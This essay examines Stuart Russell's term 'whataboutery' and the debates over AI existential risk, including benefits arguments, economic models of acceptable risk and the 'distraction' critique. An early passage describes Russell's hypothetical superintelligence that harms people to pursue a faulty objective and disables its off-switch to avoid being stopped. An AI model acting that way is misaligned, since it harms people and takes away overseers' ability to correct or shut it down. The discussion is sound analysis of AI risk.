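# Whataboutery in the AI-risk debate: Stuart Russell's term and the disputes around it

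## What did Russell mean by whataboutery?

Whataboutery means answering a claim by raising a different matter, usually with the words "What about", instead of addressing the claim. Suppose a researcher warns that a very capable AI system might escape human control, and somebody answers, "What about the lives AI will save in hospitals?" AI may well save those lives, but the answer gives no reason to think the system will stay under control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the word to this kind of exchange in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about controlling advanced AI, where he spent little more than a page on it.

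Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He also wrote what Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), calls "the leading textbook on AI". Russell argues that AI could be dangerous without any malice. Engineers normally give an AI system a fixed objective, and he thinks nobody can write down what humans want completely and correctly. A superintelligent system, meaning one much more capable than people, would pursue the faulty objective anyway. On page 138 he imagines people asking such a system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone alive tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. People couldn't count on switching it off, because a sufficiently intelligent system would disable the switch first so that it could finish its task, even if it had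 no survival instinct. Russell is therefore arguing about an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Where the word comes from

The word dates from the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that ran from the late 1960s to 1998. On 30 January 1974 The Irish Times printed a letter from Sean O'Conaill, a history teacher in Coleraine, as Patsy McGarry recalls in *In a Word . . . Whataboutism*. O'Conaill complained about people he called "the Whatabouts", who answered every condemnation of the Provisional IRA, a republican paramilitary group, with a list of the other side's crimes, from Bloody Sunday, internment and force feeding back to the Treaty of Limerick. Three days later John Healy discussed the letter in his column for the same paper and turned the nickname into "Whataboutery". Word Histories' *the coinage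 of an Irish political term* (2018) reproduces both texts. While O'Conaill had in mind people who excused the IRA, Healy blamed both communities, writing that "one Green bullet calls for a responding Orange bullet". Churchmen soon adopted the word, and in 1976 Bishop Cahal Daly told a conference that whataboutery was "one of the commonest forms of evasion of personal responsibility".

The variant "whataboutism" means the same thing, though most people now associate it with Moscow. In *whataboutery (1974), whataboutism (1993)* (2017), the lexicographer Ben Zimmer's list of early citations, the first example of this form is from Northern Ireland in 1993. Word Histories' *the emergence of the political term ‘whataboutism’ in 1978* (2018) gives an earlier one, a letter to The Guardian in which Lionel Bloch used the word against people on the left who would not listen to criticism of communist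 governments unless the critic also denounced right-wing dictatorships.

Nearly thirty years later the journalist Edward Lucas used "whataboutism" in The Economist to describe Soviet propaganda and its Russian successors. His column *The Kremlin's useful idiots* (2007) describes a London debate about press freedom in Russia, at which two Russian journalists spent their time on the faults of the British media. Lucas wrote that the British media might have those faults, "But the debate was about Russia." In a second column, *Come again, Comrade?* (2008), he said that Soviet propagandists had trained in the technique, but that it was "not a bad tactic" in moderation.

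Replies that begin with "What about" work in different ways. The journalists in London were using tu quoque, Latin for "you too", when they answered a criticism by accusing the critics of the same fault. Such a reply challenges the critics' right to complain but has no bearing on whether the Russian press is free.

Other replies change the subject. Lucas retells a Soviet joke in which a caller asks a radio station what an American manual worker earns. After a long pause, the station answers that Americans lynch black people. Lynching was a real crime, but it has nothing to do with wages, and the station raises it only because the true figure would embarrass the Soviet Union.

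Relative privation means dismissing a problem because a worse or more urgent one exists, as when someone says that poverty in a rich country hardly matters while people elsewhere are starving. The speaker does offer a reason of sorts, since time and money are limited, but it is a weak one when people could deal with both problems.

In practice, people mix these. The earliest use of "whataboutery" outside the Troubles that Word Histories found is in a 1994 article by Kathy Sheridan. She was looking back at 1970, when Irish trade unions threatened to withhold services from a touring South African rugby team. Letters to The Irish Times asked about the unions' own closed shops, which was a "you too" argument. They also asked about Irish Travellers and about Dublin landladies who turned away black lodgers, which pointed to injustice nearer home, and about the Dutch having reached the Cape before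 the Bantu, which had nothing to do with Irish unions.

### Denial, deflection and the rest of chapter 6

Russell discusses whataboutery in chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" (pp. 145–170). The chapter catalogues what he considers bad replies to warnings about AI. He allows that reasonable objections might exist but says he has "yet to see such an objection". Alexander enjoyed this and thought the severity was deserved, but he was not a neutral reader, since Russell quotes his blog with approval near the start of the chapter and again at its end.

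The first group is denial, Russell's heading for arguments that the risk does not exist, is impossible, or is too distant to matter. Some of his examples are very weak, such as the argument that calculators beat everyone at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others come from serious sources. A Stanford report suggested in passing that superhuman robots are probably not possible, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about the risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell also includes the claim that only outsiders are afraid of AI, and the related charge that people who warn about it are Luddites, after the English weavers who resisted machinery in the early nineteenth century.

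The next heading is deflection, and its wording affects what Russell can fairly claim about whataboutery. On page 154 he applies it to commentators who admit that the danger is real but still argue "for doing nothing". Some of them say that nobody can do anything about it, others stress "the importance of doing something else entirely", and others would rather people did not talk about it.

Three subsections follow, apparently in the same order. In "You can't control research", Russell responds to people who treat any talk of risk as a call for a ban and then object that a ban would never work. He answers that most people who discuss the risk want safer designs and have not asked for a ban. He adds that scientists have held back before. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic experiments, and detailed safety guidelines followed. The last subsection, "Silence", concerns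 people who would prefer not to mention the risks because fear might slow the field or reduce its funding. Russell includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with the problem. Russell compares this to not calling an ambulance after an accident on the assumption that someone will call one.

"Whataboutery" comes between those two, so it ought to be the argument for doing something else entirely. In his preview of deflection at the start of the chapter, Russell likewise describes people who think that "there are more important things to focus on than the end of civilization". A reader at this point would expect the AI examples to be about topics such as poverty, climate change or biased software.

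After deflection, Russell turns to tribalism, where a debate hardens into camps for and against a technology that concede nothing to each other. He thinks this happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In 2016, advisers to the British prime minister told Russell they feared that AI was going the same way. The rest of the chapter deals with easy fixes. People propose switching the machine off, sealing it in a box, having it work in teams with humans, merging with it, or not giving it human goals. Russell finds a few of these ideas partly useful but thinks none of them solves the problem.

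### The examples on pages 156 and 157

Russell says he learned the word from an adviser to a British politician. The politician gave speeches at public meetings, and whatever the topic, someone in the audience would ask, "What about the plight of the Palestinians?"

Russell's anecdote differs from the Irish meaning of whataboutery because nobody accuses the politician of anything and nobody makes a counter-accusation. The questioner may only want to change the subject, or may believe that the Palestinians deserve the evening's discussion more than the advertised topic does, which would be relative privation. Russell does not say which.

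He then writes that anyone who mentions the risks of AI is likely to hear "What about the benefits of AI?", and he gives two examples. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote, "Doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", and mentioned fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said during a public quarrel with Elon Musk in 2017, "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars", and went on to say the same of better diagnosis for the sick.

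Russell reads both men as claiming that talking about the risks means ignoring or even denying the benefits. He replies that this is "precisely backwards", because nobody would be building the technology if it had no benefits, and those benefits will not arrive unless the risks are controlled.

Both AI examples are about benefits. Medical errors and car accidents come up as things AI would reduce, and neither Etzioni nor Zuckerberg presents them as rival problems that deserve the attention now going to superintelligence. AI's benefits also belong to the same subject as its risks, whereas the Palestinians were a different subject from that of the politician's speech. Etzioni complains that the people making predictions have told half the story, which is neither tu quoque nor relative privation.

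The word can still cover replies that point to other problems, and many readers would use it that way. But in Russell's text, the support for that wider sense comes from the adviser's story, the phrase about "doing something else entirely" and its counterpart in the preview. He gives no example of an AI researcher or executive making the argument.

The examples don't quite fit Russell's category of deflection for another reason. By his definition, a deflector grants that the risk is real and then recommends doing nothing. Zuckerberg does neither in the words Russell quotes. Etzioni's words come from a 2016 MIT Technology Review article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity", which sounds more like denial, and Russell had quoted Etzioni under denial five pages earlier. Russell also slightly overstates what Etzioni wrote. In an endnote on page 313,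 he gives Etzioni's point as "one cannot mention risks if one does not also mention benefits", but Etzioni only complained about what gloomy predictions often leave out.

### The earlier quarrel with Etzioni

Russell had answered the same sentence three years before the book. Etzioni's article attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) had argued for taking the risk seriously, and especially his use of expert surveys. Etzioni ran his own survey, asking AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5 percent, including Russell, chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

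The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined Russell in a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, while more than half of the respondents Bostrom had asked saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or very badly for humanity. But their main objection was that the dates were irrelevant to Bostrom's argument. He had tried to explain why superintelligence could do enormous harm whenever it came and why work to prevent this should start early, and he had never claimed that it was close. Etzioni's article, they wrote, "distracts the reader from the core argument of the book".

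This is close to an accusation of whataboutery, though Dafoe and Russell did not use the word. They aimed it at the survey and at a personal attack on Bostrom, in which Etzioni quoted an anonymous researcher who likened him to Donald Trump. They dismissed the sentence about benefits separately, as "nonsense", and said it did not even fit Bostrom, who expected wonderful things from AI if people managed to control it. Etzioni published a short response that apologised for the Trump comparison and defended the survey as new data, but did not return to the benefits. Russell had therefore already rejected the sentence about benefits on other grounds when he called it whataboutery in 2019.

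Russell did not always use the term. In October 2019 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he had adapted from the chapter. It has the same quotations from Etzioni and Zuckerberg and nearly the same rebuttal, but leaves out the word "whataboutery", the adviser, the Palestinians and the heading of deflection. Russell instead introduces the quotations as another version of the charge of Luddism, which he had placed under denial in the book. Nothing in the article suggests rival problems.

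## Is "What about the benefits of AI?" a fair question?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell replies to Etzioni and Zuckerberg that nobody would be developing advanced AI if it had no benefits, and that if people fail to deal with the risks, "there will be no benefits".

The first step answers the accusation that warning about AI's risks means denying its benefits. Anyone who warns about advanced AI already assumes that companies find it useful enough to keep building. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Russell asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". But this step shows only that somebody expects to gain from AI. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades because it made engines run better, while the lead poisoned people who had no share in the profits.

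The second step holds if a catastrophe happens, because nobody would be left to benefit. But "no benefits" is too strong when the catastrophe is only a possibility. If launching a system carried a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, there would still be a 90 percent chance of getting the benefits, even if nobody had done anything about the risk.

Some benefits of AI don't depend on superintelligence. Specialised systems with no prospect of escaping human control could make cars safer and improve diagnosis. This supports Russell's case, because people could enjoy these benefits while postponing superintelligence. He suggested something similar in 2018, when his Berkeley centre held a workshop on what to do if superintelligent AI were certain to arrive within ten years. He proposed persuading developers to hold off on general-purpose agents, meaning systems that choose their own actions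 in the world, and to build an "Oracle" that only answers questions. He thought they might agree, since an Oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars.

That proposal gives up some benefit for some safety. Russell's two steps don't help anyone decide how much benefit to give up for safety, so a person who accepts both steps could want to delay superintelligence by six months or by a century.

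### The nuclear comparison

Russell supports the second step with the history of nuclear power. He says the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 severely reduced the industry's growth. According to the book, the world has commissioned nuclear plants since 1990 at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. The article gives the same fraction for net new capacity per year from 1991 to 2010, compared with the years just before Chernobyl. Net capacity also falls when old plants close, so the two claims differ.

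The article's version is about right. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts world nuclear capacity at roughly 318 gigawatts at the end of 1990 and 375 at the end of 2010, a gain of under 3 gigawatts a year. In the first half of the 1980s it grew by more than 20 gigawatts a year, with the fastest growth in 1984 and 1985. The book's version is exaggerated. Thirty-three reactors started up in each of those two peak years, and about five a year between 1990 and 2018, which is closer to a seventh of the peak rate.

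It is harder to say how much of the fall the accidents caused. Reactors take many years to build, and those that opened in the mid-1980s came from the ordering boom of the previous decade. Construction starts peaked in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island and ten before Chernobyl. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the oil shock, interest rates were high, and construction kept running over budget. The industry was already shrinking when the accidents led to stricter rules and votes such as Italy's 1987 referendum, which made the decline worse.

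Nuclear power has also continued to provide benefits. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026), an announcement from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. But capacity has stopped growing. The German reactor-safety organisation GRS puts world capacity in 2025 at 376 gigawatts, almost the same as in 2010, and nuclear power's share of electricity has fallen from a peak of 17.5 percent to under 10. Russell's phrase "greatly reduced" fits this record, but "no benefits" would overstate the loss.

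Some of the countries Russell lists as leaving nuclear power have since reconsidered. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, a RenewEconomy commentary hostile to nuclear power, points out that Belgium still shut three reactors that year. Germany carried out its plan and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. A government can change its policy much faster than it can replace a power station, so the losses Russell describes may last even where the policy has been reversed.

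The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, engineers could study Chernobyl and build safer reactors, but nobody would learn anything from human extinction, so the case for dealing with that risk in advance is stronger than the nuclear example suggests. Second, the example also supports people who ask about benefits. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nuclear power since 1970 has avoided 97.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with coal. If exaggerated fear kept some plants from opening, that fear also did a lot of harm.

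### What the warning asks people to give up

When Russell wrote the book, the question about benefits was a weak objection to most of the people he was defending, because they wanted safer designs rather than a ban. He thought at the time that nobody had proposed a plausible regulation for curbing research on general-purpose AI. Work on safer designs takes money and researchers' time, but it doesn't delay benefits such as a cure for cancer.

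Russell has since backed stronger measures. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 he signed the institute's statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell said this was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. But the prohibition has no end date, so nobody can tell in advance how much benefit people would forgo while it lasted.

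When someone proposes a pause, "What about the benefits?" is a reasonable question about what the delay would sacrifice. The answer depends on how much value the delay would lose and how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose, as an illustration, that launching a superintelligent system today carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, that a catastrophe is worth 0, and that success is worth 1,000 units now or 990 after a delay. Launching now is then worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 units on average. Waiting is better if it raises the chance of success above 900 ÷ 990, or about 90.9 percent, so the delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.9 percentage points.

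If success is worth 50 units, launching now is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. Success after the delay is worth 40, so waiting is worse even if it removes the danger completely. At 100 units, waiting would break even only if it removed all the danger.

In this example, great benefits are a reason for patience, because a bad launch would lose more, even though some people raise the benefits to argue for speed. But the result depends on the loss from delay staying at 10 units however large the benefits are. If AI would save lives, people die during the delay, and the loss grows with the benefits.

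### Jones's price for extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year for as long as people run it, but each year adds a small chance that everyone dies. He compares that chance with the value of a year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and policymakers' usual figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption.

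Jones shows that people should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. That value is 6 today. With a risk of 1 percent a year the ratio is 10, so people should run the AI for some time. A 2 percent risk lowers the ratio to 5, which is already less than the value of a year of life, so the best choice is never to switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the best choice depends on a single percentage point.

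The other important number is γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, if γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is above 1, consumption can only make a life so good, so rich people have little reason to risk their lives for more of it.

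In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes once, at the start, instead of every year. AI can also halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case. The last two columns assume that AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
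|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the two lower rows, which are closer to what economists usually assume, unlimited wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, but longer life changes it a great deal. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units", since each is a chance of dying. Caring more about the future doesn't necessarily make people in the model more cautious. When Jones gives later years more weight in the infinite-consumption case, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change the death rate, but rises to 91 percent if AI halves it.

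These figures do not settle whether to pause. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk, which is what supporters of a pause want. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added pauses to the model, and in August 2025 he corrected an error in his code. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

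Jones later asked how much society should spend on making AI safer, assuming that somebody will develop it anyway. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

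He then allows for the chance that the money achieves little. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year is still worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even with no weight on future generations, and the average across his simulations is above 8 percent. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones takes AI's benefits as seriously as Etzioni or Zuckerberg did, and concludes that society is very likely spending too little on the risk.

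### Bostrom's surgery patient

Nick Bostrom, the target of Etzioni's 2016 article, later wrote a long paper about the benefits of AI, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to comparing building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, and names Russell among the people who do so. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might cure most of what kills them.

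His simplest calculation assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, everyone could permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

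This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. The calculation also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses later in the paper, lowers the threshold to about 44 percent on his own figures. The calculation also allows only two choices, launching now or never.

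Most of the paper is about how long to wait before launching. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year, so waiting makes sense only while safety work improves the odds of a good launch by more than that each year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then without discounting it is best to launch at once when the risk starts at 5 percent, to wait about eight months when it starts at 20 percent, and to wait more than nine years when it starts at 50 percent.

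Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away, and safety work then advances rapidly for about sixteen months. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best pause after the system is ready lasts exactly as long as this period of rapid progress. He therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment. Russell signed a 2023 letter that called for a much earlier pause. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. He also worries that a pause could push the work into military programmes or become a permanent ban. A leading developer could avoid many of these problems by using its head start to take extra precautions, though he thinks current leads are only a few months.

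The paper counts only people alive now. Bostrom says that future generations would need a separate analysis, and his earlier 2003 work showed that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays reduced existential risk. A reader who cares about humanity's whole future could therefore accept all of his arithmetic and still want a much longer pause. Even among the living, old, ill and poor people would gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people would lose less by waiting.

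Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, a caveat readers have tended to overlook. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he was reporting Bostrom's view and not his own. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Still, Bostrom doesn't use the benefits to avoid discussing the risk, since he accepts that it may be very high and includes that possibility in his calculations.

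### Benefits first, in 2025

Politicians and executives have mostly been less careful. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He gave no estimate of the danger and no reason to think that people could control a system more capable than themselves. Russell's complaint about Zuckerberg applies more strongly to this speech, because Vance explicitly set safety aside.

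Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was just as hopeful in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, but he put the steps in a different order. He wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term, and only then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman therefore accepts Russell's second step, that the benefits depend on dealing with the risk. He doesn't say how likely he thinks failure is, or what OpenAI would do if superintelligence were ready before alignment was solved.

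## Is "it distracts from present harms" the same move?

Another common reply to warnings about extinction is that they draw attention and resources away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and wrongful arrests. This distraction argument resembles Russell's story about the Palestinians more closely than the question about benefits does, because the speaker brings up a rival problem.

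### What the critics said

Two public letters made the argument prominent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for its six-month pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023).

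The pause letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the hazards of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected, though they liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. In a reply quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted people to worry about the exploitative practices of AI companies. Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute, summarises the reply in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which lists transparency, accountability and labour practices as the proper concerns of regulators.

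In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes and criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

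*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other examples. In June 2023, Gebru called the warnings a diversion by the same people who had put large sums into AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in April 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

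Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make a longer version of this argument in *AI and the falling sky*, published in the Journal of Medical Ethics. The paper opens with a Buddhist tale about a hare who feels a fruit land on its head, decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from algorithmic bias, false information and threats to privacy. They still want people to take existential risk seriously alongside these other concerns, which is a milder conclusion than the tale suggests.

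A 2025 article from the think tank Brookings took a similar position. It welcomed the move away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit and recommended that policymakers and researchers spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent problems. The article also said it was crucial for policymakers to understand the existential threat.

### Three different claims

Critics who call existential risk a distraction may be making any of three claims, and many make more than one.

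The simplest version of the argument is that people can ignore existential risk because other harms exist. This is relative privation, and it is whataboutery in the plain sense. A biased hiring system is a real problem, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would stay under human control. Nature's headline, taken alone, is an example of this mistake, though the editorial contained other arguments.

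Few critics rely on this claim alone. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay answering the Center for AI Safety's statement, comes close to doing so. It lists the Covid-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change, then asks whether extinction from AI is "equally pressing". But the statement had called AI risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so comparing that risk with other problems is a direct answer.

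Jecker and colleagues make a weaker comparison. They assume that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential risks, and they find it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about the others. They give no evidence for the assumption, and governments could remove the inconsistency just as well by doing more about nuclear weapons.

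A better argument is that attention is limited, so one concern crowds out the other. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how this might happen. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many dangers, and people take cues from one another about what matters. They also describe a conflict between policies. Restricting the open release of AI models might make sense as a defence against a system that escapes control, but it could make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

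The claim that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms is empirical, and it could be false. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that publicity for one field can enlarge the budget for both. Suppose funders spend 100 units on AI's effects on society, with 80 going to present harms and 20 to existential risk. If the total is fixed and existential risk gets 40, present harms drop to 60. If publicity raises the total to 150 and existential risk gets 60, present harms get 90, which is more money than before but a smaller share.

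The remaining claim is that companies promote talk of extinction to attract investment and escape regulation. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that advanced AI is safe. It would be a reason to give executives' warnings less weight, which is how Jecker and colleagues use it when they discuss conflicts of interest. The claim has less force against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology's dangers.

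### When the critic thinks the risk is unreal

Many proponents of the distraction argument also believe that AI poses little or no existential risk. Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI might destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors wrote of "imaginary" digital minds. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to Hinton by warning against science fiction "dressed up as science".

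Under Russell's headings this is denial rather than deflection, because a deflector accepts that the risk is real. It isn't whataboutery either, as long as the critic argues for the denial. Häggström complains that people in AI ethics, the research community centred on present harms, rarely do. Richards and colleagues are an exception. They argue at length that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a hostile system would need a fully automated economy before it could do without them, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then.

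If they are right, even a small diversion of money is a waste, but some diversion is justified if there is a serious chance that everyone will die. Much of the dispute about distraction is therefore about the size of the risk, which nobody can determine by counting headlines.

Price thinks the two sides have unequal burdens of proof, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside would need to be extremely confident, and he doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to justify such confidence.

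Richards and colleagues compare this style of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any probability above zero. They note that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could kill everyone. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His principle is a reason for somebody to examine the risk, but it is no guide to how much money or legislative time the risk should get, which is what Brookings and many other critics dispute.

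### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues try to state the distraction argument precisely enough to test. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of public policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

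The second premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the question is whether they are true. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument "largely unsupported".

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper defends a cause that his employer promotes, so its reasoning deserves a careful check.

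The reply about investment is persuasive. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings about extinction. The reply about executives is also reasonable. The executives had money and influence before anybody asked them about extinction, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

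The paper is weaker on how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of stopping staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. An apology during a scandal is weak evidence of what a company tells legislators at other times. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that frightening the public would be a risky strategy, since frightened voters want more regulation. But a company might welcome rules for systems it hasn't built if those rules replaced ones for the products it sells now.

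Their main example on legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Concern about existential risk therefore did not stop him from acting on present harms. The example doesn't show how much time legislators and campaigners spent on the vetoed bill, or what they would otherwise have done with that time.

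The reconstruction's four effects also leave out the simple one that Richards and colleagues describe, in which people with limited time turn from one problem to another. Swoboda and colleagues address it only briefly, saying that attention is not always zero-sum and citing some "suggestive" evidence. They also accept that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. Their paper answers the claim about motives well, but whether such talk crowds out other problems is an empirical question.

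### What the evidence measures

The largest test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

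The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. The third experiment found a smaller rise, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

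In the second experiment, the existential headlines did lower the perceived impact of immediate harms, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the corrected result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. "No consistent evidence" of distraction is a fair summary, but the paper's title is a little too confident. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

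A more important limit is that the questionnaire asked everyone about immediate harms. If a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about wrongful arrests, its readers may never think about wrongful arrests, whereas the survey questions reminded participants of immediate harms. The experiments show that people who hear about both problems can worry about both, but not which problem an editor or a committee would drop.

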